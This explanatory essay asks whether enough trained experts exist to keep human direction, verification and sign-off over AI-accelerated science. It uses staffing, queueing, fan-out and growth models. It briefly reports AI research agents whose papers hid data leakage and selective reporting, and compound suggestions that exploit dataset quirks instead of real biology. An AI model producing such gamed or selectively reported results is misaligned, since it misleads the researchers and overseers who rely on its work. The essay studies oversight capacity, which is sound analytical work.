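# Are there enough trained people to keep human judgement in control of AI-accelerated science and engineering?

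## What it means for human judgement to stay in control of research

Human control of research means that people decide which questions to study and how far to pursue them, check whether the results are right, and take responsibility for those results before anyone builds on them. For most of the history of science nobody had to spell this out, because people also did the rest of the work themselves. AI systems now do a growing share of it. An AI agent, a system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with limited human input, can search the literature, propose a hypothesis, write and run the code for an experiment, and draft the paper. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) describes an agent system called FARS that started on 12 February 2026, ran for about 417 hours and wrote more than 166 papers.

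Whether there are enough trained people to control work that arrives at this rate depends on what those people have to do. Direction is the choice of questions, methods and stopping points. Verification, or checking, establishes whether a result is correct and means what its producers claim. Sign-off is a named person's acceptance of responsibility for a result before others rely on it. On a small project, one scientist does all three and hardly notices the differences between them. The differences start to matter when an AI agent does part of the work, because a person can still direct the research but no longer verify its results, or can sign off on work that nobody verified.

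### From question to use

A drug search by Gary Peltz at Stanford University illustrates the stages. He wanted to find existing drugs that would treat liver fibrosis, the scarring process behind 1.4 million cirrhosis deaths a year. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026), an essay on AI agents in science, describes the search. It is probably a favourable case, because one of the company's own products performs well in it.

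Peltz set the question by choosing the disease and limiting the search to existing drugs. For the method, he picked two candidates from his own reading and long experience, and Co-Scientist, an agent that directs subagents to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, picked three. In the execution stage, the drugs were tested on live human liver cells. Neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's three blocked fibrosis and also promoted regeneration of the liver cells.

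The next step is checking the result, which only begins with an assay. Someone has to ask whether the controls were adequate, whether another laboratory would see the same effect, and whether cells in a dish represent a patient well enough. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) describes successive levels of checking, each of which supports a different claim. Checking one figure or one step of a theorem supports only that component. Running the released code shows what outputs it gives. Reproduction repeats the analysis on substantially the same data, while replication gathers new evidence. At the highest level, someone successfully uses the result elsewhere. Saying that someone checked a result can therefore mean anything from a glance at a citation to a new experiment.

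The next stage is acceptance, when a journal, a company's review board or a regulator enters the result in its record. This stage includes sign-off, in which an investigator, an editor or an official puts their name to the result. The last stage is reliance, when other laboratories design experiments around the finding and a trial enrols patients. People still verify the finding by using it, but this check comes late, and an error that would have taken an afternoon to fix at the checking stage now takes much more to put right.

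Control does not require a person at every stage. Peltz gave up nothing important by letting a machine choose drugs, because its choices were tested in living cells before anyone accepted them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), an August survey of AI systems that do research, examines who takes the initiative in each system, who judges novelty and evidence, whether the system runs experiments without approval at each step, whether it revises its hypotheses when results come in, and how much of the process its builders disclose. The survey treats these questions separately because a machine may carry out every task in a project while a person still makes the judgements, or while nobody does.

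### Approval in name only

Nominal approval is sign-off by a person who lacked the time or the knowledge to object. Suppose one scientist had read FARS's output for eight hours on each of the seventeen or so days it ran. That makes about 139 hours, or 50 minutes a paper, which is not enough to rerun much code or investigate a weak baseline. The scientist could still have signed off on all 166 papers. Pal and Mueller found that an automated reviewer gave about three quarters of the first 103 papers scores in the narrow range between 5 and 6, so the scores would have given only modest help in choosing which papers to check closely.

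Even with enough time, a competent person signing off on AI work may fail to judge it properly because they are checking the wrong part of the work. Ding and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and Wang (2026) in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on its visible output, and the agent never completed a full task. The faults were in the program's logic and internal state, and many different internal faults look the same from outside. Once the feedback drew on the code itself, the work converged again.

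An accept-or-reject entry in a log looks the same whether the reviewer worked hard or approved the work with little scrutiny. The survey's count of 24 runnable research systems suggests how little evidence outsiders have. Builders disclosed some point of human involvement for 88 per cent of the systems and released code for 83 per cent. They released the random seeds or execution traces that would let a reviewer reproduce a run for only 38 per cent, and reported any check that the findings were new for the same share. The 88 per cent is weak evidence of human control, because it includes systems where a person merely supplies the topic or a template. The figures are also rough. Only one coder read the papers in full. A second, working from the abstracts of ten of them, agreed on 90 per cent of the labels for released materials but only 60 per cent of those for novelty checks.

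Approval has substance only if the signatory has enough time to examine the work, enough training to find faults, access to the parts where faults occur, and the standing to refuse. Outsiders can rarely observe these conditions directly, so a check that leaves evidence is more useful to them than a signature. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026), for example, contrasts a paper whose computation has been rerun and whose data have been rechecked with one marked only "reviewed".

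### Correct, and understood

A person can have excellent reasons to believe a result without knowing why it is true. Mathematics shows this gap most clearly, because a computer can settle much of the question of correctness. In formal verification, someone writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. The need for this predates AI agents. The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes how Tom Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, with hundreds of pages of argument and extensive computer calculation. After years of work, the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to have a machine check it. Even after a machine check, the formal statement may not match the claim the mathematician had in mind, and comparing the two takes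 someone who knows the subject.

On 11 September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. In it they call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A famous solution used to lead to years of talks and simplification, and ideally to a textbook account that a student could follow. The medallists fear that a fast supply of true-or-false answers will leave that work undone. AI proofs may also make the work harder because, according to The Decoder, Tao finds that they often lack the usual account of how they were found.

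Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed with the medallists within days, in one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that the classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any single mathematician can fully absorb. Interpreting what an AI system produces may take many mathematicians, and he does not think this need be a defect. His argument has some force as an answer to the medallists, but it adds to the concern about staffing because so many specialists may be needed.

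Knowing that a result is correct is enough only for somebody who wants to use it exactly as stated. A person has to know something of why it is true to choose the next question, or to notice that a colleague is applying a theorem outside its conditions. In Google DeepMind's essay, Alex Davies, who works on AI for mathematics, imagines a world where machines make the discoveries and mathematicians understand them and decide what to pursue next. People in such a world would keep control of the direction of research only as long as their understanding kept up with the discoveries, even if every discovery were verified.

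### Short of people, of specialists or of hours

Review capacity is the hours of expert checking available in a specialty in a year. An expert is someone trained well enough in the specialty to find an error that a generalist would miss. Capacity can run short because a field has too few trained people, or because a crowded field has too few experts. According to Zong and Zhang, NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, drew on more than 20,000 reviewers for 21,575 main-track submissions in 2025, but that total does not show whether any particular theorem reached someone able to find an error in it. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead Co-Scientist, warns that a single invented claim on page 10 can ruin a whole output, and catching it may take a scientist with deep expertise.

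It is also possible that the specialists exist but have no time. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, cites data from a large manuscript-submission system in which the share of review invitations that people accepted fell from 43 per cent in 2018 to 22 per cent in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled over the eight years of data. If the two periods match closely enough, reviewers accepted about as many invitations as before, and the rate fell because requests increased. Achim cautions that acceptance rates measure answers to single requests, and that total capacity also depends on the size of the reviewer pool.

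It is useful to distinguish these shortages because their remedies differ. More doctoral places address a lack of people, but only after years. If an editor's two competent referees are busy now, paying them or relieving them of other duties might help. Where the right specialist exists but the editor does not know of them, better matching helps, and *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) proposes using AI for this. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that an author constructs an argument once, while each reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. The demand for hours therefore grows with both the number of results and the number of people who need to check a result for themselves.

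### What is scarce?

Editors struggled to find reviewers long before AI agents. Google DeepMind divides research into ideation, the search for the best candidate solution, and validation, and argues that agents have made ideas and candidates plentiful and fairly cheap while validation remains slow and costly. Ding and colleagues found the same gap in the systems they coded, nine of which use results to decide the next step. Seven of the nine rely on an internal score or similar signal, and the developers' claim for an eighth has no outside support. Only one uses a physical measurement to choose the next experiment, and that materials platform dates from 2020, before language-model agents. The exact count is somewhat uncertain because the two coders agreed on autonomy only 50 per cent of the time, less than on any other label.

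People who accept this picture still disagree about which step limits the output of the whole process. Some say it is human checking. Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, describes verification as slow, expensive and often dependent on human expertise, and doubts that peer review can grow as fast as the supply of hypotheses. In Achim's economic model, once papers become easy enough to produce, ambitious scope no longer distinguishes stronger researchers, more scrutiny goes to weaker work, and reviewers may respond by offering less of their time.

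Others think laboratories and instruments are scarcer than trained people. Google DeepMind says that for much of science "the lab sets the pace", because cell lines, for example, need time to grow however many biologists are waiting. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. About 44 per cent said that their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 per cent had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. The researchers recruited through online panels, so heavy users of AI may be over-represented. The survey also gives some support to the view that trained people are scarcer, since 46 per cent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that saved time checking its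 output. Faster laboratories also still need expertise. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds, but researchers later disputed whether it had correctly identified what it made.

A third camp expects AI to do most of the checking, which would make the number of trained people matter less. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's work on a mathematical agent called Aletheia, predicts "proof indigestion" and wants automated verification to become standard. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a working system that proposes errors in a mathematical solution and then separately tests whether each is real. It aims to discard bad solutions while losing few good ones, so that experts review only those that remain. Tests on three mathematical benchmarks support the method, but how much labour it saves depends on how many candidate solutions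 there are to filter. If the number of candidates grew tenfold, for example, a filter that removed nine in ten would leave experts as busy as before.

Zong and Zhang object that current automated checkers still miss many serious errors, though better systems may fix this. They also argue that, however good the machines become, people and institutions must answer for what enters the shared record and be able to contest it. Benchmarks measure accuracy, so they cannot refute this claim about responsibility. But the claim does not show that many people are needed. A few people could sign off on a great deal of work if good machine checks reduced the effort each needed to give meaningful approval. The disagreement is about how far those checks can be trusted when producer and checker may share blind spots.

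The positions differ on what would happen if a field gained one expert and nothing else changed. If human checking is the bottleneck, the field would produce more verified results. If laboratory capacity is the bottleneck, the expert would join the queue for instruments. If machines already check well, the expert would barely affect the pace, but may matter a good deal when something needs to be refused. The effect could easily differ between a Lean proof, a predicted protein function and a clinical trial.

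Whether a field has enough trained people depends on how many it needs and how many are available. Direction, verification and genuine sign-off take a certain number of expert hours a year in each specialty, and a staffing formula can convert those hours into the number of people needed. The number available depends on how many people have the right training in that specialty and how many hours they can spare for this work after teaching, their own research and other work.

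## Calculating how many experts are needed

The number of experts a field needs for checking equals the hours of checking it generates in a year divided by the hours each expert can supply:

N = (V × s × k × h) / (H × u)

The table defines the symbols and gives values for a worked example. These values are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and don't describe any real field.

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
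|---|---|---|
| V | results a year | 10,000 |
| s | share of results that someone checks | 1 (all of them) |
| k | reviewers per result | 2 |
| h | hours per review | 20 |
| H | hours each expert can give to reviewing in a year | 200 |
| u | highest tolerable utilisation | 0.8 |

The top line comes to 400,000 hours of review a year. Utilisation is the share of review capacity in use. An expert who has 200 hours a year for reviewing, about half a day a week, can take on 160 hours of work at a utilisation of 0.8. The field therefore needs 2,500 experts.

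Because the factors multiply, an error in any of them changes the answer by the same proportion, and V is harder to estimate than it looks. *Symposium* (2026), which describes a framework for recording what research agents do, suggests that an agent used by one researcher can plausibly generate and test dozens or hundreds of hypotheses in a day. At a hundred a day, that researcher would reach the assumed 10,000 in a little over three months. Most of the hypotheses would presumably fail, and nobody outside the laboratory would need to check the failures, so V should count only the claims that someone puts forward for others to use.

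The discarded tests still matter to a reviewer. If an agent tests a hundred false hypotheses at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about five will look true by chance. A reviewer who sees only those five has to find out about the other 95, which adds to h. Good records reduce h. Ding and colleagues note that the "robot scientists" of the 2000s, which ran yeast experiments in a closed loop, logged their hypotheses and the origin of each claim in machine-readable form, so a reviewer could audit them. Few of the recent systems in their survey release anything comparable.

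Suppose V doubles every year for five years and the other values stay the same. Output rises 32-fold, and the field needs 80,000 experts. It can manage with the original 2,500 only if s × h falls 32-fold. Reviewers could spend about 37 minutes on every result instead of 20 hours, or keep the 20-hour reviews and check about 3 per cent of results. Dropping from two reviewers to one would offset only one of the five doublings.

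### Waiting time

If experts could fill every reviewing hour, the worked case would need 2,000 people instead of 2,500. The extra 500 are needed because work arrives irregularly, and a reviewer with no spare time can never catch up after a busy month.

The simplest queueing model has one server (here, one reviewer) and jobs that arrive at random and vary randomly in length. The average time from a paper's arrival to its finished review is the average review length divided by 1 − u, where u is the reviewer's utilisation. That is 5 times the review length at 80 per cent utilisation and 20 times at 95 per cent. If reviews average 20 hours and the reviewer has 200 hours a year for them, a paper takes an average of 100 reviewing hours, or half a year, to come back at 80 per cent utilisation, and 400 hours, or two years, at 95 per cent.

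These multiples depend on how irregular the work is. If every review took exactly 20 hours, the waiting time would halve, and the totals would be 3 and 10.5 times the review length. Waits grow longer when work arrives in bursts, and agents can produce it that way. FARS, the system that wrote more than 166 papers in 417 hours, finished one about every two and a half hours and then stopped.

When work exceeds capacity, the queue keeps growing, so there is no average delay to calculate. The 2,500 experts can review 12,500 results a year if each uses all 200 hours. If the field produces 14,000, the backlog grows by 1,500 every year.

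### Why specialisation raises the number

A large group of reviewers who share one queue can run closer to full capacity than a single reviewer can, because a surge for one is usually offset by a lull for another. The square-root staffing rule calculates how many reviewers such a group needs. It starts with the load, R, which is the number of reviewers the work would occupy if it arrived perfectly evenly. When papers arrive at random, the number of reviews that need doing at any moment typically fluctuates by about the square root of R, so the rule adds that many extra reviewers, or some multiple of that number. If the margin is one square root and the pool of reviewers is large, about 22 per cent of papers have to wait for a free reviewer.

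One pool with a load of 100 then needs 100 + 10 = 110 people. If the same load is split evenly among ten separate pools, each pool needs 10 + 3.2 = 13.2 people, for a total of about 132. Rounding up to whole people gives 14 per pool and 140 in total. The separate pools need more people because a free expert in one specialty cannot help with the queue in another.

The worked case has a load of 2,000, and the total depends heavily on how finely the field divides:

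| Equal specialties | Load in each | Reviewers in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,045 | 2,045 |
| 125 | 16 | 20 | 2,500 |
| 500 | 4 | 6 | 3,000 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2 | 4,000 |

The assumed utilisation of 0.8 therefore suits a field of about 125 specialties with 20 reviewers each. In a field with much narrower specialties, it would be too high, and papers would wait longer than planned. A specialty with only two reviewers would also lose half its capacity when one takes a sabbatical. Training people to review in a neighbouring specialty helps with both problems by partly merging the two queues, but only if they become experts in that specialty too.

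### Supervising agents while they run

Experts also have to direct agents that are still working. Fan-out, an idea from robotics, is the number of machines or agents one person can supervise at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is roughly the time a person then needs to put it back on course. Each robot takes up a fraction of the person's time equal to interaction effort divided by the sum of interaction effort and neglect time, and fan-out is the inverse of that fraction.

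If a research agent can run alone for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention, it uses a sixth of its supervisor's time, so fan-out is 50/10 + 1 = 6. At any moment the supervisor is dealing with one agent while the other five run.

Six agents per supervisor is the most that is possible, because it requires the agents to need help strictly one after another. If running and interaction times vary randomly around the same averages, the standard queueing model applies, which was developed for mechanics who look after several machines. Under that model, the supervisor is busy only 81 per cent of the time, yet each agent waits about 14 minutes for its 10 minutes of attention, and about four agents are running at any moment instead of five.

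Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting of this kind to the fan-out model. According to Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, a drone waits while the operator deals with other drones and while the operator responds to a new situation. When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits, predicted capacity fell by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators had lost track of what was happening. It fell by 36 per cent even in a highly automated system where people stepped in only for exceptions. Instead of six research agents, a supervisor would be able to handle about two with a 67 per cent reduction, or about four with a 36 per cent reduction.

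The basic equation has some experimental support. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, had groups of eight people race simulated robots through mazes for cash prizes. They wrote fan-out as activity time (how long a robot makes progress after a command) divided by interaction time. Simple robots that stopped at any obstacle had an average fan-out of 1.46, while robots that planned a route around nearby obstacles averaged 5.11. With fewer obstacles in the maze, the figure for the planning robots rose to 9.09. Fan-out depends on the task as well as the machine, so a figure from routine data cleaning is a poor guide to the fan-out of an agent working on an open problem.

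Increasing speed had the opposite effect. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simple robots without making them more capable, fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89 because the robots reached the next obstacle sooner. The total ground covered per unit of time, calculated as speed multiplied by the number of active robots, hardly changed (7.6 at the lowest speed, 8.0 at the highest) because the operators were already the limit. Similarly, if research agents reached difficult decisions three times as fast but handled them no better, a supervisor would be able to manage fewer of them, with little gain in total output.

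Engineers still use the ratio to plan fleets. *FleetScape* (2026) reports timings from three pilot studies of drone inspection in which each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Half of these interventions took about 5 seconds and the rest took 38 to 51 seconds, so one operator could handle roughly nine to twelve drones. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work that found a similar range, eight to twelve robots, and adds that an operator can manage more by giving one command to many robots at once. This could save a scientist effort in directing fifty agents to run variants of one experiment, but it would not reduce the time needed to check fifty different results.

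Developers who run several coding agents at once mostly report smaller numbers. For *ParallelPilot* (2026), Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers, eight of whom usually ran three sessions at a time. Some of the practitioners in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) run between three and eight. Long and colleagues also tested a planning and monitoring tool with 16 developers on short tasks. It raised the average peak number of agents from 2.31 to 3.25 and the rate of finished tickets by 63 per cent, but the developers reported no significant gain in control or in how well their interventions redirected the agents. The larger number is thus a better guide to how many agents a person can keep busy than to how many they can control. Nobody could control agents by reading everything they write, because agents write much faster than people read.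 Long and colleagues cite a measured output of 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an average adult reads about 5.

Developers can lengthen neglect time by handing some of the supervision to agents or automated tools. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes one developer who assigns agents to notice when another agent is stuck, and another who has built a relay between two agents that freezes and alerts its owner if anything odd happens. This reduces human supervision only for problems that the relay or the watching agent can recognise.

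To convert fan-out into a number of staff, a planner also has to allow for working hours. Suppose a field keeps 600 agents running around the clock. If each supervisor oversees six agents, the field needs 100 supervisors on duty at any moment. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works perhaps 1,600 of them, so the field has to employ about 550 people. If each supervisor oversees three agents, it has to employ about 1,100. If the same experts also review finished work, the hours they spend supervising must be subtracted from H.

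### Where the assumptions fail in research

A queueing model keeps h fixed, so overload shows up as delay. But reviewers under pressure can shorten their reviews instead. Results then come back on time while approval becomes nominal, and an administrator who monitors only the waiting time will not notice. People may also check one part of the work carefully and approve another with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without close review. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but they suggest that one value of h cannot describe everything a supervisor has to check.

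The fan-out equation includes neglect time, but in research nobody may notice when that time has run out. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that seems to make good progress as it gets closer to its target, until it reaches a dead end and has to turn back. Similarly, an agent may build a month of analysis on a mislabelled dataset while its supervisor sees no reason to intervene.

Reviews also depend on one another more than the formula implies. If half of all results come back once for a second full review, the worked case needs 3,750 experts. When someone finds a fault in a result that others have used, the later work must be rechecked too, so one error can cause a burst of reviews years later. The formula also treats reviewers as a separate workforce, but the people who can check work in a specialty are usually those who publish in it. If agents help them write more papers, V rises, and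 H may fall because they spend more time directing their agents.

Finally, some checks need equipment or time rather than reviewers. Google DeepMind gives the example of José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, whose laboratory took most of a decade to explain how certain superbugs pass on antibiotic resistance. Given the problem, Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first of five within two days. The agent's speed did not shorten the experiments that established the explanation, and extra reviewers would not have shortened them much either. A fuller estimate would calculate the numbers of experts and laboratory places separately, and the scarcer of the two would limit how fast results could be checked.

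### Checking a sample

Finding out whether a body of work has a problem seldom requires checking every result. Suppose 1 per cent of results are faulty. The chance that n random checks all miss the faults is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent at n = 299. So 299 random checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fault. This number is nearly the same for any large collection. For 10,000 results, it means checking about 3 per cent of them, which reduces the staff needed in the worked case from 2,500 to 75.

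A sample of 299 checks gives the field an estimate of quality, but it leaves most faulty results in use. If 10,000 results contain 100 faulty ones, the sample will find about three of them and miss the other 97. If output grows 32-fold at the same fault rate, 299 checks are still enough to detect the problem, but the number of faulty results rises to 3,200. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they meet. If they catch only half, the field needs 598 checks. Sampling is also very unlikely to catch a rare disaster. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single dangerous result among 10,000, reviewers would have to check 9,500.

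*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) describes a biology laboratory whose AI system suggests 10,000 compound variants, 1 per cent of which exploit quirks of the dataset instead of real biology. Mo concludes that human review is impossible. This is right if review means checking every compound, but checking a sample would probably expose the fault. Once a chemist recognised the quirk, a program might be able to search the remaining compounds for it.

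Mo's own proposal has three tiers: automated checks, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and full review for high-stakes claims. Checking by risk helps because faults and their consequences are unevenly spread. Assume that a risk score places 80 of the 100 faulty results in the riskiest tenth, and that reviewers catch every fault they see:

| Policy | Results checked | Faults found on average | Experts needed |
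|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 100 | 2,500 |
| Random sample | 299 | 3 | 75 |
| Riskiest tenth | 1,000 | 80 | 250 |
| Riskiest tenth, plus 299 at random from the rest | 1,299 | 81 | 325 |

On these assumptions, a tenth of the staff finds four fifths of the faults. The method misses any faults in results that the score rates as safe. One of Mo's triggers for human review is low confidence by the agent, which does not catch an agent that is confidently wrong. The random checks in the last row are there to test the score. They take 75 people and find less than one extra fault on average. But with only 20 faulty results among the 9,000 that the score rates as safe, 299 checks have only a roughly even chance of including one.

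Sampling also bears on whether AI systems can check each other. Mo objects that an automated verifier would need verifying too, and that the chain has to end in human judgement. That does not require people to repeat every check. If experts examine 299 randomly chosen results that the verifier accepted and find no fault, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of its acceptances are wrong. They would have to repeat this when the model changes, which Mo notes can happen without announcement. They would also miss any fault that people and machines are equally bad at seeing.

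### Mo's five-year extrapolation

The worked case assumed that output doubles once a year. Mo considers much faster growth, with the gap between scientific output and the ability to check it widening by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 within five years. Mo bases this range on data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR tracks the length of tasks that agents complete in half of their attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Mo cites a doubling time of seven months for this length, shortening to four months in 2024–2025, and assumes that human capacity for checking stays constant.

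Five years is 60 months, so one doubling every seven months gives 8.6 doublings, or a factor of about 380. Mo's lower figure comes from rounding down to eight doublings, which gives 256. One doubling every four months gives 15 doublings, or a factor of 32,768.

Applied to the worked case, these factors would mean between 950,000 and 82 million experts. Small changes in the doubling time greatly change the result. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would give a factor of more than a million over five years. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so even the present end of the trend is uncertain. The assumption of constant human capacity matters much less. If the number of reviewers grew by 5 per cent a year, capacity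 would be 28 per cent higher after five years, which is small compared with a factor of 380.

The weakest step in the calculation is the inference that longer tasks require more checking. METR measures how long a task agents can manage, but the staffing formula uses the number of results and the hours each review takes, h. For some work, h hardly depends on the length of the task. An expert checking a Lean proof, for example, only has to compare the formal statement with the intended claim, however long the proof is. If checking time grew with the square root of task length, Mo's range would shrink to about 20 to 180.

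For other work, the amount of checking could plausibly grow in proportion to task length. Mo cites Luo and colleagues (2025), who evaluated two open-source AI Scientist systems and found faults, such as data leakage and selective reporting, that readers could easily overlook in the final paper. Finding these faults required the logs and code from the whole run, and longer tasks usually produce more of both. Checking could even grow faster than task length if a reviewer has to trace how an early choice affected many later ones.

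The extrapolation also leaves out the number of tasks. Even if agents could not do longer tasks than they do today, laboratories that ran ten times as many agents would have more work to check. Mo's range could therefore be too low as well as too high. It is a reasonable calculation of how much longer agents' tasks might get if the trend continued, but it is not a forecast of how many reviewers science will need.

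### Estimating a whole field

Mo gives a growth factor without a headcount, and the fan-out studies count machines per person, so neither shows how many experts a whole field needs. Estimating that number would require V and h for each specialty, because a surplus of reviewers in one does little for a shortage in another. It would also require a realistic value of H, because changing H alone can turn an apparent surplus into a shortage. NeurIPS had about 20,000 reviewers and 21,575 submissions in 2025. If each reviewer could supply 160 hours a year, as in the worked case, the conference would have about 148 hours for each submission. If each could supply only 15 hours, it would have about 14 hours for each submission, and three reviewers sharing a paper would get less than five hours each.

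## Economic models of what a shortage would do to discovery

If a field produces more results than its experts can check, it can hold results until a person checks them, which slows discovery, or let people use them unchecked, which weakens human control and lets errors spread into later work. Software developers already face this choice. An MIT Sloan article describes people reviewing AI output line by line while the systems write more code than anyone can realistically audit, and reports that "often, the code ships anyway."

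Suppose a field produces 40,000 results a year with the help of agents, but its experts can check only 10,000. Suppose also that one result in ten is wrong and that a check always finds the error. If every result has to be checked before release, the field releases 9,000 correct results a year and no false ones, and 30,000 join the backlog. If it releases the unchecked results as well, it puts out 36,000 correct results and 3,000 false ones. Releasing unchecked results is better only if a false result does less than nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. That threshold rises to 99 times if 1 per cent of results are wrong, and falls to one if half are. A bad suggestion for a chemical synthesis may waste another laboratory's afternoon, but a wrong drug dose could easily do more than nine times as much harm as a right one does good.

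Harm also accumulates when results build on one another. Under the second policy, about 8 per cent of released results are false. A later project that relies on ten released results, picked at random, has a 55 per cent chance of including at least one that is false.

### The speed limit

Computer engineers have a formula, Amdahl's law, for how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster:

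S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/a)

S is the overall speed-up, p is the share of the original time that the accelerated part took, and a is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 days. AI can take over 80 of them, and people need the other 20 to direct and check the work. If AI does its part ten times faster, the 80 days become 8, the project takes 28 days, and S is about 3.6. If AI does its part instantly, the project still takes 20 days and S is 5.

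After the tenfold speed-up, people's work takes up 71 per cent of the remaining time, so further gains have to come mostly from shortening that work. Making the AI another ten times faster would cut the project from 28 days to 20.8, while halving the time people's work takes would cut it to 18.

The formula assumes that each stage starts after the previous one ends, so a supervisor who checks early results while the agent works on later ones can save some calendar time. Extra experts may not shorten a single check by much, but they let a field run more projects at once. If one scientist used to do all 100 days of work on a project and now does only 20 of them, a fixed group of scientists can complete at most five times as many projects as before, and doubling the group doubles that limit.

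Like waiting times, S doesn't show whether checking has become more efficient or just less thorough. Halving the human part gives a speed-up of about 5.6 either way.

### Weak links

Amdahl's law takes the list of tasks as fixed. In practice, a field can sometimes make up for scarce human work with more machine work, for example by running extra simulations so that an expert has fewer doubts to resolve. Economists represent this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

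Y = [sM^ρ + (1 − s)H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, M is the work done on machine tasks and H is the work done on human tasks, all measured relative to a starting level of 1. The weight s is the importance of machine tasks at the start. The elasticity σ measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other, and ρ is σ rewritten to suit the equation. When σ is below 1, the two kinds of work are poor substitutes. At σ = 0.5, with H held at 1, the function becomes Amdahl's law, with s in place of p and M in place of a.

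The table holds human work at 1 and sets s at 0.8:

| σ | Output if machine work rises tenfold | Output if machine work is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 5.6 | 625 |
| 1 | 6.3 | no limit |

Any σ below 1 puts a ceiling on output, but at 0.8 the ceiling is so high that it would hardly matter for decades. We would need to know σ for the particular research to tell whether a shortage of experts would stall discovery or only hold it back a little.

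Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this kind of reasoning to the production of ideas in 2017. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they found that AI could in principle replace people in generating ideas and set off runaway growth, but that the sectors hardest to improve would keep growth bounded. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones calls the hard-to-improve tasks weak links. He notes that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. *AI in Science*, an NBER book chapter by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), reports Charles Jones's calculation that, because cognitive labour accounts for about a third of GDP, automating all of it without limit would raise output by only 50 per cent. Amdahl's law gives the same answer, since 1/(1 − 1/3) is 1.5.

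Jones developed the argument into a full model with Christopher Tonetti. In the model, either capital or labour can do each task, and each has its own productivity in that task. Machines improve faster than people, so growth rises when a task passes from people to machines, but the tasks left to people then limit total output. Jones and Tonetti fitted the model to US history since the 1950s and simulated continued automation. Agrawal and colleagues report that simulated output was only 4 per cent above its constant-growth path after 20 years and 19 per cent above it after 40. According to a Princeton summary (2026), explosive growth may still come, but with a 75-year delay. These results do not depend on doubts about the technology, since Jones readily accepts very rapid growth in AI capabilities, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*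 (2026). However, the simulation covers a whole economy, and research could have more or fewer weak links than the average industry.

The main objection is that the human share doesn't have to stay fixed. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a model by Davidson and colleagues (2026) in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. If the human share of a project halved every year from 20 per cent, the ceiling would double every year, from 5 to 10 to 20. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines the opposite case for AI research, in which the human-only share shrinks too slowly and human tasks take up more and more of the cost of research until they determine its pace.

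In growth models, every human task is an obstacle that automation has yet to remove. But people may want to keep direction, verification and sign-off even when a machine could do them. The human share of the work would then stop shrinking at the level control requires, and that level would limit the speed-up. If human tasks still took 20 per cent of the original time, discovery could become at most 5 times faster, while at 2 per cent the limit would be 50 times. Keeping people in control could therefore slow discovery fairly little if they could do it in a small part of the original time.

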